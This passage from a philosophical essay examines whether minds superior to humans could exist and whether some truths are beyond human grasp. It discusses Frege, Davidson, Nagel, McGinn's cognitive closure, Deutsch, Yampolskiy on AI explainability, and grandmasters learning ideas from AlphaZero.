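The principle and the supposition may both be true, but nobody can know both. Kant could have suspected that the question could not be settled, but he could not have known this if he also knew his own principle. Gomes and colleagues suggest that this might explain his silence.

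### Beings with a contrary logic

Kant's categories are so abstract that it is hard to say what thinking without them would involve. The laws of logic are a clearer test. The German logician Gottlob Frege published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. According to the *Translators' Introduction* (2013), he uses the foreword to criticise psychological approaches to logic, especially Benno Erdmann's work. If the laws of logic only describe how people think, then beings who think differently will have different laws.

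Frege asks us to imagine finding beings whose thinking has a different form from ours, and asks who would be right. Broadview Press' *The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (2011) presents them as a tribe whose laws of thought contradict ours, and who act accordingly. The laws of ours that they contradict presumably include "If A and B, then A" and "2 + 1 = 3".

This question has no answer on the psychological approach, because each set of laws correctly describes the people who follow it. Frege thinks it must have one. In a passage in the collection of quotations *Gottlob Frege*, he writes that being true is different from being taken as true, even by everybody. He regards the laws of logic as laws of truth, so if two people disagree about a law, at least one of them is mistaken.

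The disagreement is hard to describe in enough detail to make the tribe a real alternative. Suppose a man agrees that it is raining and cold but denies that it is raining. If he means what we mean by these words, he has made a mistake. If he uses "and" as we use "or", we have mistranslated him, and he has said nothing we disagree with, because "it is raining or cold" is true when it is cold and dry. And if no translation makes sense of what he says and does, we no longer have a reason to think that he is judging anything.

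Frege's interpreters disagree about whether a being could think without acknowledging the basic laws of logic. According to Willert (2024), in *Do Logical Aliens Think?*, Frege wrote that we must acknowledge these laws or "abandon judgement altogether". Some interpreters take him to mean that a being who did not acknowledge them would not be thinking. Others say that he was only telling us how we ought to think, and that a being could think illogically all the time and be wrong. Willert argues against this second group.

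Frege's remark is plausible if it concerns a being who accepts no logical laws. People make mistakes in logic every day and are still thinking, but we can recognise their mistakes only because we understand most of what they say. If a being's supposed thoughts had no logical relations to each other, nothing would make one of them a belief that it is raining rather than a belief about something else. Conant's *Search for Logically Alien Thought* begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that to draw a limit to thought, we would have to think both sides of it. If reasoning against the basic laws of logic is not thought, we have not described a kind of thought that lies beyond us.

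People can use different logics when the difference is milder. A well-known proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The square root of two is irrational, and raising it to the power of itself gives a number that is either rational or irrational. If that number is rational, it is our example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of the square root of two gives exactly 2, which is also an example. Mathematicians called intuitionists reject this proof because it does not show which case holds. Other mathematicians rely on the law that something is always either so or not so, but intuitionists accept this only when there is a way to show which. They decline to assert the law in general, but they do not contradict it, and mathematicians on both sides can follow each other's proofs.

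A mind with better judgement than ours might therefore reject a logical law that we accept, and might be right to. Frege allows that something everybody takes to be false could still be true. But it is much harder to conceive of the better mind being right to reject a law like "If A and B, then A". To work out what would follow if it were right, we would have to infer the truth of each part of the story from the truth of the whole, which uses the law that the mind rejects.

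### Davidson on untranslatable languages

Even a mind that shares our logic might have concepts so different from ours that we could not express its thoughts. Philosophers and anthropologists often speak of conceptual schemes, which are ways of sorting the world or experience into kinds of things. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we cannot make sense of a scheme radically different from ours. His argument has five main steps:

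1. To have a conceptual scheme is to have a language. Two languages express the same scheme if people can translate each into the other.
2. A scheme completely different from ours would therefore be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To recognise it as a language, we would need some sign other than being able to translate it. The usual suggestions are that a language organises the world or our experience, or that it fits them.
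4. We can organise something only by sorting the things in it, and picking out those things takes concepts much like ours. To fit all possible evidence is simply to be true.
5. The completely different scheme would therefore have to be largely true but untranslatable. We cannot make sense of this, because we do not understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.

Davidson mentions a quicker argument, that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. He thinks this is unsatisfactory as it stands, because it comes close to making translatability part of the definition of a language. He believes that anything we cannot translate is not a language, but thinks this has to be argued for.

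The link between schemes and languages is more plausible for some kinds of thought than others. Davidson observes that a person needs many precise beliefs and intentions to assert that perseverance keeps honour bright. He doubts that we could intelligibly attribute such beliefs to anyone whose words we could not translate. This seems right for beliefs about honour, but some of what makes a mind good at a task may never be put into words. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play learned from examples rather than translated sentences. Davidson might reasonably deny that the patterns they learned are concepts in his sense. Even so, two minds that speak the same language could have learned different patterns of this kind, and one could judge better as a result.

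His point about organising is more convincing. He compares it to tidying a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts inside. Someone told to organise the closet itself, but not the things in it, would be bewildered. A language can sort things in ways that ours does not, but we can say so only if we can pick out the things it sorts. The argument still allows another mind to draw finer distinctions among things we know about, but it rules out explaining a completely alien language as another way of organising the same world.

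The last step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth. For each sentence of a language, the theory should state when that sentence is true. If we state the theory in English, one of its results for German should be:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The right-hand side translates the German sentence, so we must be able to translate a language before we can state a theory of truth for it. But it does not follow that a sentence we cannot translate is untrue. Speakers of an alien language could state a theory of truth for it in their own words. Someone who knows no German can also believe that what a German weather forecaster has just said is true. Davidson would say that we understand this belief because somebody else could translate the forecaster's words. Still, he admits that Tarski's test does not define truth and only suggests what truth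 in different languages has in common, so it gives weak support to the claim that nothing untranslatable could be true.

### A chain of translators

Davidson himself raises an objection to using translatability as the test of whether something is a language. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we cannot translate Plutonian into English. If a little is lost at each step, a long enough chain will reach a language we cannot translate at all. For example, suppose each language can express nine tenths of what the next one can, and the losses are independent. English could express 81 per cent of Plutonian, but only about 12 per cent of a language twenty steps away, and about 1.5 per cent of one forty steps away.

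Davidson replies by asking how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

That doubt would be reasonable if the Saturnian's word were our only evidence, but we could have more. Suppose we had traded with Saturnians for years without misunderstandings. One day a Saturnian listens to a Plutonian, warns us in familiar words that a comet is coming, and the comet arrives. We would have good reason to think that the Plutonian had said something about a comet. We would then have a translation of one Plutonian remark, so translation would not have failed completely. But the Saturnian could then tell us that Plutonians had reported something similar about speakers further along the chain. Our evidence would get weaker with each step. Still, the objection requires only some evidence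 that those speakers have a language, and Davidson's reply does not rule it out.

Davidson sets aside a simpler case when he says he will neglect "possible asymmetries" in translation. A better mind might understand everything we say while we understood little of what it said to others of its kind. It could speak English with us, answer our questions correctly, and tell us that some of its thoughts have no English equivalent. We would then have evidence that what it spoke with its own kind was a language, and that we could not translate what it said. Aquinas's angels are similar, since they can use our sentences to speak about things they know in another way.

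Davidson could reply that a mind that speaks English has much in common with us, so our failure to translate it is only partial. He discusses partial failure too. Suppose a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl. She may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, but if she can see it well, she more likely uses the word "yawl" differently than we do. To interpret anyone, we have to work out their beliefs and the meanings of their words together. Davidson says we can begin only by assuming that they are right about most things, as we see them, and he calls this charity.

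Davidson concludes that we could never have grounds for saying that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from ours. When they seem to differ from us, nothing forces us to attribute the difference to their concepts rather than their beliefs. But he allows that people can differ, and says that our claims about differences become clearer as we share more language and opinions. He also thinks that local failures of translation make sense. A better mind could therefore have many concepts we lack, as long as it shared enough of ours for us to notice the difference.

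Charity creates a problem when the other mind is a better judge than we are. If we assume that it is right by our standards, we may interpret its best insights as ordinary opinions or as mistakes. A novice who saw AlphaZero withdraw its queen during an attack might conclude that it was trying to avoid losing her. The novice could correct this by watching the rest of the game, since it is clear who wins. Where no result shows who was right, charity could permanently keep us from recognising the other mind's better judgement.

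### People with a mental age of nine

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. *Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) reconstructs the dispute in detail. Nagel argues against the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. By "we" he means people whose mental abilities are not dramatically better or worse than his own. The claim allows that we may have much to learn, but denies that a superior being could conceive of things we never could.

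Nagel says that his opponents try to show that the notion of something beyond our thought makes no sense. We have to use general concepts such as existence and truth to form that notion. According to Edward, their crucial premise is that if even one of our general concepts applies to a thing, concepts within our grasp can represent all of its properties. It would follow that our idea of what exists extends no further than our ideas of the particular kinds of things that exist.

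Against this premise, Nagel asks us to consider people with a permanent mental age of nine. We understand truths that these people never could, and beings as far above us as we are above them might understand truths that we never could. Nagel concludes that there may be aspects of the world that we cannot conceive of. This leaves open whether any such truths exist and whether minds like ours could never understand them.

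Edward objects that this does not answer Nagel's opponents. They already know their view is counterintuitive, and hold it because they think they have good reasons. Nagel explains why it is natural to reject their premise but does not say what their reasons are or what is wrong with those reasons. In particular, he never discusses Davidson's appeal to Tarski. Edward compares Nagel's argument to arguing against determinism by explaining why it is intuitive to believe in free will.

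The objection is fair to Nagel's argument as Edward presents it, but the example can support a stronger argument. Suppose everyone in a community has a mental age of nine, and one of them repeats Davidson's argument. She cannot translate a lecture on calculus into anything that she or her friends could say. If her argument implies that the lecturer is expressing no truths, its conclusion is false, so one of its premises must be false, even if we don't know which. But she can translate what the lecturer says about the weather and lunch. The example therefore counts against the claim that people can express every truth in their own language, but not against the claim that the idea of a completely untranslatable language makes no sense.

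Edward also argues that Nagel's opponents would be wrong even if their crucial premise were true. He imagines a child watching a game of chess. One player resigns, and the others explain to the child that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows all the pieces and rules, so the explanation contains no concept he lacks. He still cannot follow it, and tests show that he can only ever follow simpler cases. Similarly, we might have all the concepts needed to state some truth and still be unable to understand the statement.

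Edward thinks this means that Davidson need not accept the claim Nagel attributes to him. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, a shorter piece restating the point, distinguishes the claim that we can translate every true sentence of another language into ours from the claim that we can conceive of everything that exists. Davidson makes only the first claim, and he can consistently add that we would be unable to understand some of the translations.

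This is a good defence of Davidson, but the minds it allows for do not differ from ours in kind. Suppose the losing player has thirty possible replies at each turn. The child has to consider 30 replies to check that there is a forced mate in two, but may have to consider 27,000 sequences of replies to check a mate in four. This is difficult because the child's memory and attention are limited, and a mind that worked like ours, but faster and with a better memory, would not have the same difficulty. People with a mental age of nine may also lack concepts, and if they do, it is not clear that we could translate calculus into their language just by using more of their words.

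Nagel describes the claim he attacks as a form of idealism, the view that nothing exists independently of minds. Edward argues in *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?* that it is not, because someone could believe that everything is the sort of thing we could conceive of and also that mountains and foxes would continue to exist if all minds disappeared. Nor does idealism imply that we can conceive of everything. People with a mental age of nine have thoughts and feelings with features that they cannot conceive of. Our minds may likewise have features that we cannot conceive of, even though those features could not exist without us. Nagel himself has suggested that we may need new concepts to understand consciousness.

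### Which differences we can conceive of

We can fairly easily conceive of a mind that has richer concepts than ours but shares enough of our beliefs for us to talk to it. Adults stand in this relation to children, and experts to beginners. We can describe such a mind by what it gets right, and by learning from it we can come to share part of its thinking. Even if some of its concepts were beyond us, we could still know what many of them were about. Davidson's argument does not rule out any of this.

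A logic more cautious than ours, such as the intuitionists', is conceivable because we can learn to reason with it. We have no comparable grasp of a mind that correctly rejects "If A and B, then A". An intellect that knows without reasoning falls between these two cases. We can describe Aquinas's angels without obvious contradiction, and we have small-scale experience of knowing in this way. Kant, however, tells us little about the intuitive understanding except how it differs from ours.

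Nobody has shown that the idea of a mind whose thoughts are completely untranslatable is contradictory, and Davidson's argument against it depends on a debatable claim about truth. But all we can say about such a mind is that it thinks and that we couldn't express any of its thoughts. We have no way to distinguish this story from one about a noisy object that has no thoughts.

A mind with no thoughts that we could express also could not have superior judgement in the sense used so far, which means being right more often than people on the same questions. It would have no opinion about whether it will rain tomorrow, for example, so it could not be better than us at predicting rain. If we could tell that it had answered one of our questions, we would have translated its answer. A mind that judges better than we do must therefore have some thoughts in common with us, even if we cannot understand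 most of its thinking.

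## Truths that humans could not grasp

A mind could share many of our thoughts and still know things that no human could ever understand. Philosophers say that dogs are "cognitively closed" to prime numbers, because their minds cannot form the concept. If humans are also closed to some truths, a better mind could have an advantage over us that no amount of teaching could remove.

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term cognitive closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain that ignorance counts as closure only if the obstacle lies in the mind. Our inability to observe a galaxy beyond the edge of the visible universe is not closure, because a cleverer creature on Earth could not observe it either. The obstacle must also be insurmountable in principle, so people are not closed to a fact they never discover because they run out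 of money or interest.

### Chomsky, Fodor and McGinn

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. How parents pass on traits to their children was an unsolved problem until biologists worked out the structure of DNA, but it was never a mystery. *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (Vlerick, 2014) compares this distinction with Chomsky's theory of language. In that theory, children can learn a language from limited evidence because they have an innate universal grammar, which also restricts the languages they can learn. Chomsky thinks that people similarly have an innate faculty for forming scientific theories, which lets us form some theories but not others. Scientists of another species might have a different faculty and discover theories that we never could.

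The comparison with language supports only the weaker conclusion that some theories would not come naturally to people. Even if no child could pick up an alien language by listening, an adult might slowly work out its rules with a notebook. People might also reach such theories by a slower route.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more general argument in 1983. Vlerick sets it out in steps, roughly as follows:

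1. Human minds have a structure of their own. (A brick has none, and it learns nothing.)
2. Any mind with a structure of its own is limited in what it can think.
3. A mind with such limits cannot form some true and important beliefs about the world.
4. So there are true and important beliefs that humans cannot form.

Fodor also believed that every basic concept is innate, and that people form new concepts only by combining basic ones. If he was right, we might lack a basic concept that a true science needs and have no way to acquire it. Vlerick finds this view of concepts implausible, since it implies that Aristotle already had all the ingredients for the concept of a proton.

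McGinn, unlike Chomsky and Fodor, says which truths are beyond us, and his main example is consciousness. We know that brains produce experiences, but he thinks we have no idea how they could. "How can technicolour phenomenology arise from soggy grey matter?" he asks. He is sure there is an ordinary scientific answer, no stranger in itself than the answers to questions we have solved. He thinks the best explanation of our long failure to find it is that our minds cannot form the concepts it requires.

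McGinn supports this with a conjecture that people understand things by identifying simple elements and the rules by which they combine, which he calls Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings. In linguistics, for example, we explain sentences by showing how grammar combines words. McGinn claims that nobody can explain conscious states as combinations of parts of the brain, so our way of understanding things does not work for them.

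His inference to the best explanation is weak because our failure has other good explanations. Brain research is young, and the question itself may rest on a mistake. Vlerick and Boudry compare it to asking how an eternal soul enters and leaves a body, a question that has no scientific answer if there are no eternal souls.

### One fact, many representations

Vlerick accepts that our minds have limits but rejects the third step of Fodor's argument. A creature that can represent things only in certain ways may still be able to represent everything. He imagines one creature that locates points in space using coordinates, and another that repeatedly divides space into smaller frames. Perhaps neither can think as the other does. But if the second creature starts with a square metre and divides each side into ten parts three times over, it can locate a point to within a millimetre, just as the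 first can by giving coordinates in millimetres.

This shows that closure does not follow merely from our minds having limits, though, as Vlerick acknowledges, it doesn't rule closure out. The two creatures do equally well because their systems are equally rich. A creature whose only numbers were "one", "two" and "many" could not represent the difference between 17 sheep and 18. Fodor's argument gives no reason to think that our limits are like this creature's rather than those of the creature with the frames.

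The example also separates having concepts that we could never acquire from knowing truths that we could never know. A better mind might use such concepts only to reach conclusions that we can reach in our own way. We could then know everything it knew, even though we could not grasp its thinking from within.

### Having an answer without finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry further distinguish representational closure, where people could never produce a true theory of something, from psychological closure, where they could never grasp a theory intuitively, even with it in front of them. People can find a false theory intuitive, as astronomers did for centuries with Ptolemy's theory that the sun goes round the earth.

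McGinn claims that we are representationally closed to the link between mind and brain. But he describes our situation by writing that the head spins and that the link seems eerie. Vlerick and Boudry reply that this is evidence only of psychological closure. Physicists are just as bewildered by the idea that a particle can be in a superposition of two places, yet they use the equations of quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions.

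*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) discusses a simpler example from geometry, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture a tesseract as they can picture a cube, but anyone can work out how many corners and edges it has. We can label each corner with four digits, each 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. An edge joins two corners whose labels differ in one digit. Four edges therefore meet at each corner, and since every edge has two ends, there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives the right answers for a cube, which has 8 corners and 12 edges.

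Given this distinction, we cannot infer closure from bewilderment, but McGinn has a reply. Physicists have a successful theory they find strange, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how brains produce experiences. Suppose neuroscientists could predict everyone's experiences from brain scans. McGinn could still say that they had found out which brain states go with which experiences, but not why. Vlerick and Boudry would agree that this is not enough, because they think understanding a subject requires a coherent network of true beliefs about it. The dispute is therefore about whether people could ever build such a network for consciousness, and our present confusion is weak evidence either way.

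### Minds with tools and colleagues

Vlerick also accuses defenders of closure of considering only what people can do unaided. McGinn once compared our intellectual limits to our inability to fly, and said we shouldn't even try to fly. Vlerick points out that we fly in aeroplanes. Similarly, with pencil and paper, a ten-year-old can solve problems that an adult couldn't solve in their head.

McGinn might answer that tools make us faster without giving us new kinds of thought. Vlerick replies that tools have changed how people reason. He thinks an unaided person cannot help regarding space and time as absolute, but Einstein rejected this view using mathematics and the work of earlier scientists.

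Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens notice that humans evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Our biology has hardly changed since then, yet we now have theories of both. People have also pooled what they know. The scientific community understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

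Metaphors can extend understanding too, and people can build one on top of another. Isaac Newton explained how planets orbit the sun by imagining a cannon on a mountaintop. Once people had grasped planetary orbits, Ernest Rutherford could use them to explain the atom, with electrons circling a nucleus. In the follow-up *Demystifying mysteries*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2021) argue that there is no fixed limit to the ways we can combine such aids. Their earlier paper compares animals to adding machines, which can do only one thing, and humans to computers, which can run indefinitely many programs. If human understanding has a limit, they expect reaching it to feel like sinking into a swamp, with each step harder than the last, rather than hitting a wall.

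This makes it rash to declare any particular question beyond us. But people could keep learning forever and still never reach some truths. Suppose each generation learns half as much as the one before. Every generation would learn something new, but all later generations together would never learn more than the first did, because ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never adds up to more than 1.

Tools can also give us an answer without anyone understanding why it is right. In 2016, three computer scientists settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers like 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest. The question was how far one can count up from 1, colouring each number red or blue, without making all three members of a triple the same colour. The answer is 7,824. Their proof that nobody can include 7,825 took up 200 terabytes, which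 would take a person about 250,000 years to read at 25 characters a second.

Mathematicians can understand the question, the answer and the program that checked the proof, so they have good reason to believe the result. But no human will ever follow the whole proof. A better mind might follow it easily, and might even see a pattern that makes most of it unnecessary. We could use a computer to confirm that such a mind was right without understanding the result as it did.

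Boudry and colleagues require defenders of closure to show that no possible combination of tools would help with a supposed mystery. This is fair to ask of McGinn, who says that human intelligence will never explain consciousness. To know that, he would need to know a great deal about consciousness, the human mind, and why the mind is unsuited to explaining consciousness. But someone who says only that there are probably some truths we could never grasp does not need to identify any, so does not have to meet this requirement.

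### Counting other species

*What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) offers a statistical argument for this more modest claim. No other species can understand all of our science and mathematics, so none can fully understand reality. Wolpert treats those species as a sample and asks what we should expect of our own.

He uses Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the probability that the next case will have some feature from how many earlier cases had it. If *s* out of *n* earlier cases had the feature, the probability is:

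(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, we thought every frequency of the feature from 0 to 100% equally likely. In Wolpert's sample every species falls short, so *s* equals *n*.

| Species in the sample, all falling short | Probability that humans fall short too |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 99.9999999% |

Wolpert cites the billions of species that have ever lived and concludes that there are almost certainly truths humans cannot grasp. He admits that the argument is crude.

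The calculation misapplies the rule, which works only if we know nothing that sets the next case apart from the earlier ones. None of those billion species can write, so the same calculation would put the probability that humans can write at about one in a billion, even though we know that they can.

Humans also cannot fail Wolpert's test, because a species fails it by not understanding something that humans understand. Comparing other species with us therefore gives no information about whether there is something that we fail to understand. If we restrict the sample to other species with language and mathematics, there are none on Earth, and the rule gives 50%, its starting figure before any observations.

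Optimists make a similar mistake if they rely on the history of science. Boudry and colleagues point out that people once found it bizarre that the earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space, and have since got used to these ideas. They take this as grounds for optimism about today's strange theories. But the history of science includes only theories that people managed to think of, so it would leave out any true theories that no human could think of.

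Wolpert has a better argument from biology. Brains use a great deal of energy for their weight, so natural selection should not give a species abilities that use a lot of energy unless it needs them. Understanding all of reality did not help anyone survive on the savanna. McGinn argues similarly in *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, and concludes that we live in "a need-to-know world". Both have to allow for abilities that arose as by-products, since humans can do quantum mechanics, which our ancestors didn't need either. The argument is some reason to expect gaps in our abilities, but we can't infer from it what is in the gaps or whether tools could fill them.

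Wolpert also tries to say what a gap might be like. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, has no concept of a question. He asks whether understanding reality requires something equally basic that we could never imagine. As a possible sign of this, he notes that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols. This may be because such strings suit reality, or because we can't manage anything else.

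We know that finite strings can't express everything. There are more infinite sequences of digits than computer programs, so most of these sequences have no program that prints them. A mind that could take in a whole infinite sequence at once might know facts about it that we could never state. But we can still describe these sequences indirectly, and a short proof in ordinary symbols shows that they exist, even though we can't write them down. If we lack something as basic as questions, we can't yet describe it even indirectly.

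### Are humans universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can explain anything that can be explained. He therefore rejects the suggestion that other minds could understand what we cannot. If those minds merely had more speed and memory, he argues, we could make up the difference with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. He thinks that believing in minds that differ from ours in kind amounts to believing in the supernatural, because a realm that only superhumans can explain is as arbitrary as the gods of Greek myth.

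The charge about the supernatural is unfair to McGinn, who thinks that the truths we cannot grasp are natural. The people in Nagel's example, who have a permanent mental age of nine, would be wrong to call calculus supernatural because they could not understand it. Deutsch is right that "only a superior mind could explain this" is a poor reason to stop looking for an explanation. But assuming that something is beyond us could be a bad policy even if the thing really is beyond us.

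The claim about speed and memory has more support. A computer is universal if, given enough time and memory, it can run any program that any other computer can run. Ordinary computers are universal apart from their limited memory. A person with enough paper is universal too, since anyone who can follow simple instructions can carry out a program by hand. If thinking is a kind of computation, a person could carry out any thinking in this way.

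A person can carry out a computation without understanding it. A patient nine-year-old could check a proof by comparing each line with a list of permitted moves, without knowing what the proof was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who cannot read Chinese but gives good answers to written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man doesn't know what any of his answers mean.

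One reply is that the man and the book together understand Chinese, even if the man alone does not. Perhaps they do, but this does not help Deutsch. Suppose a woman with unlimited time and paper carried out, step by step, everything that goes on in a mind far better than ours. Even if the process understood some deep truth, she might not, just as one of her neurons is not aware of what she is thinking.

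She might come to understand the truth herself if the extra memory became part of her own mind, for example if surgeons gradually added to her brain and she remembered and reasoned with the new parts as easily as with the old. Whether humans could grasp the truth would then depend on whether we count her as human. She might also be unable to explain it to anyone who lacked the additions, just as a physicist cannot explain semiconductors to a toddler.

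Deutsch thinks that people are general-purpose explainers, though he does not simply equate computing with explaining. He tentatively assumes that there is nothing between this general ability and much narrower ones, because he knows of no plausible argument that there is, so his claim is a conjecture. Our lack of examples of a higher level is not surprising, since we have only one species of explainer to study.

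### Weaker and stronger machines

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues for the opposite conclusion by comparing minds with automata, the idealised machines of computer science. Automata come in classes, and machines in a higher class can recognise patterns that machines in a lower class cannot.

The simplest kind of machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It cannot check in general that a row of opening brackets is followed by an equal number of closing brackets. Suppose the machine has four states. It might read zero, one, two, three or four opening brackets, and at least two of these five possibilities must leave it in the same state. From then on it will process those two rows identically, although they need different numbers of closing brackets. A machine that can also keep a stack of tokens can do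 this check by adding a token for each opening bracket, removing one for each closing bracket, and checking that none are left at the end.

Yampolskiy thinks the difference between superintelligent machines and us would be roughly like the difference between a stronger machine and a weaker one. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, so a machine that could hold a trillion would seem to us to have infinite memory. He expects we would be unable to follow some of its explanations.

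The analogy does not establish a difference in kind. Any physical machine has finite memory, so strictly speaking the superintelligence belongs to the weakest class too. If we ignore limits on paper and time, people can run any program the superintelligence can. Yampolskiy concedes that people would be in the same class given infinite time, but says they would fail in practice. A mind would belong to a higher class only if it had something like an oracle, an imagined device that answers questions no ordinary program can decide.

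Recognising a pattern is also different from understanding it. Nobody could live long enough to check a row of a trillion brackets, but children can understand what it takes for the brackets to match. The machine with the stack could check the row without understanding anything. We therefore cannot infer what a mind can understand from what it can process, or the reverse.

Yampolskiy argues, on more practical grounds, that for some AI decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and understandable. Suppose a neural network decides whether to grant a loan by combining a hundred facts about the applicant. If the explanation lists every fact and its weight, it is accurate but too complicated to be useful. If it mentions only the two most important facts, people can follow it, but it is inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision.

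This standard for explanations is too strict. It can be accurate to say that a bridge fell because a bolt was missing, even though the fall also depended on the weight of every car. But Yampolskiy is right that some results may have no short explanation. If an answer is correct only because of the combined effect of a billion small facts, no summary will show why. People could not grasp such a truth, even with all the concepts they needed, because the explanation would be too long.

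### What the grandmasters learned

Someone can believe that humans cannot grasp some truths without believing that any mind could be much better than ours. McGinn takes this position in *Limits of Intelligence*. He argues that reality is limited, so there is only so much to be intelligent about. He thinks nobody could be vastly better at draughts than a good player, and he doubts that even highly advanced aliens would be much better than us at logic or chess. He guesses that humans are about nine tenths of the way to the highest possible intelligence.

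Chess is a bad example for him, because a beginner can learn all the rules in an afternoon and still not know which move is best. Logic is similar, since mathematicians knew the rules of inference long before anyone could prove Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaZero's superiority to human champions shows how much room for improvement there was. The experiment in which four grandmasters studied its ideas is the best test so far of whether people can learn what such a machine has discovered.

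Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that AlphaZero acquired late in its training. They examined positions in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before trying to teach an idea to people, they taught it to a much earlier version, which at first chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. Training on examples of the idea improved its play in new positions of the same kind much more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In 50 rounds of training, the earlier version reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of playing against itself. An idea can therefore be far easier to learn from a teacher than to discover.

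They also checked whether the ideas were new to people. They fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games into the network, and measured how many independent directions its internal activity varied in. In one late layer, there were 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, though it does not show what. Fewer than 1.8% of candidate ideas passed both the teachability and novelty tests.

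All four grandmasters did better after the lesson. One went from finding none of AlphaZero's moves to finding 42% of them. The others went from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. The scores may understate what they learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

One of the ideas is to make an apparently pointless move to provoke a weakness. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on a square where a pawn can chase it away, then retreats it to the good one. The pawn's advance weakens the defences around the enemy king, and in one line of play it makes a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles of this type before the lesson, and in two of four new ones afterwards.

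A grandmaster did not learn another of AlphaZero's ideas, which was to give up a pawn for space and active pieces, often at some risk to one's own king. Before the lesson, he found the right first move in a puzzle of this type but missed AlphaZero's follow-up. After the lesson, he rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle because he thought it would let his opponent stay ahead in material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the idea may be especially difficult, or that he needed more examples.

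These results count against assuming that whatever a superhuman machine knows must be beyond us. They are weaker evidence on whether people could acquire entirely new basic concepts, because the idea about provoking weaknesses is closely related to familiar ones, such as gaining space and recapturing pieces. The researchers think that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in when it considers such ideas relevant. Fodor could accept all of this, since he allowed that people can learn new combinations of concepts they already have.

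An experiment like this can show that humans can grasp an idea, but it cannot show that no human could. If a machine kept winning with some idea and every attempt to teach that idea to people failed, it might be that no human could grasp it, but we would see the same failures if nobody had yet found a good way to teach it.

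## From conceivability to possibility

There may be truths that no human could grasp and minds that could grasp them. Nobody has met such a mind, so the case that one is possible rests partly on our ability to conceive of it. Philosophers have argued for almost four centuries about how strongly conceiving of something supports the claim that it is possible.

### Descartes, Arnauld and Hume

Descartes's argument in his *Meditations* (1641) goes roughly as follows:

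1. I can clearly and distinctly conceive of myself as a thing that thinks and has no body.
2. God can bring about anything that I clearly and distinctly conceive.
3. So my mind could exist without my body.
4. If one thing could exist without another, they are two different things.
5. So my mind is not my body.

In step 2, Descartes moves from what he can conceive to what is possible. He mentions God, but says it does not matter what power would separate mind and body, as long as something could.

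The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that a beginner in geometry could use the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. A beginner who knows what a right triangle is but has not learned Pythagoras's theorem might think that one with shorter sides of 3 and 4 centimetres could have a longest side of 6 centimetres. He sees nothing wrong with this until somebody fits four copies of the triangle into the corners of a square with sides of 7 centimetres, leaving a tilted square in the middle. The large square has an area of 49 square centimetres and each triangle has an area of 6, so the tilted square has an area of 25. Its sides are the longest sides of the triangles, which must therefore be 5 centimetres long. Arnauld suggested that Descartes might likewise know his own mind without knowing everything about its nature, and so fail to notice that it had to be bodily.

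Descartes replied that the beginner can think of the triangle without thinking of the theorem, but cannot clearly conceive of the triangle while denying the theorem. He said that he could, by contrast, conceive of his mind while denying that it had any bodily features. Failing to notice something is different from being able to deny it coherently. But before his lesson the beginner would have said that he could deny the theorem too, and he needed a better geometer to correct him. Descartes gives us no way to tell on our own whether we are in the beginner's position.

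In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume turned the inference into a general principle, that "nothing we imagine is absolutely impossible". We can form the idea of a golden mountain, so there could be one. He used the principle to argue that it is not absolutely necessary for everything to have a cause, because we can conceive of something beginning to exist without one.

Hume also inferred impossibility from inconceivability. We can form no idea of a mountain without a valley, so we regard it as impossible. This inference is risky if some concepts are beyond us. Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine would be wrong to conclude that whatever they cannot conceive of is impossible.

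### Imagining a situation

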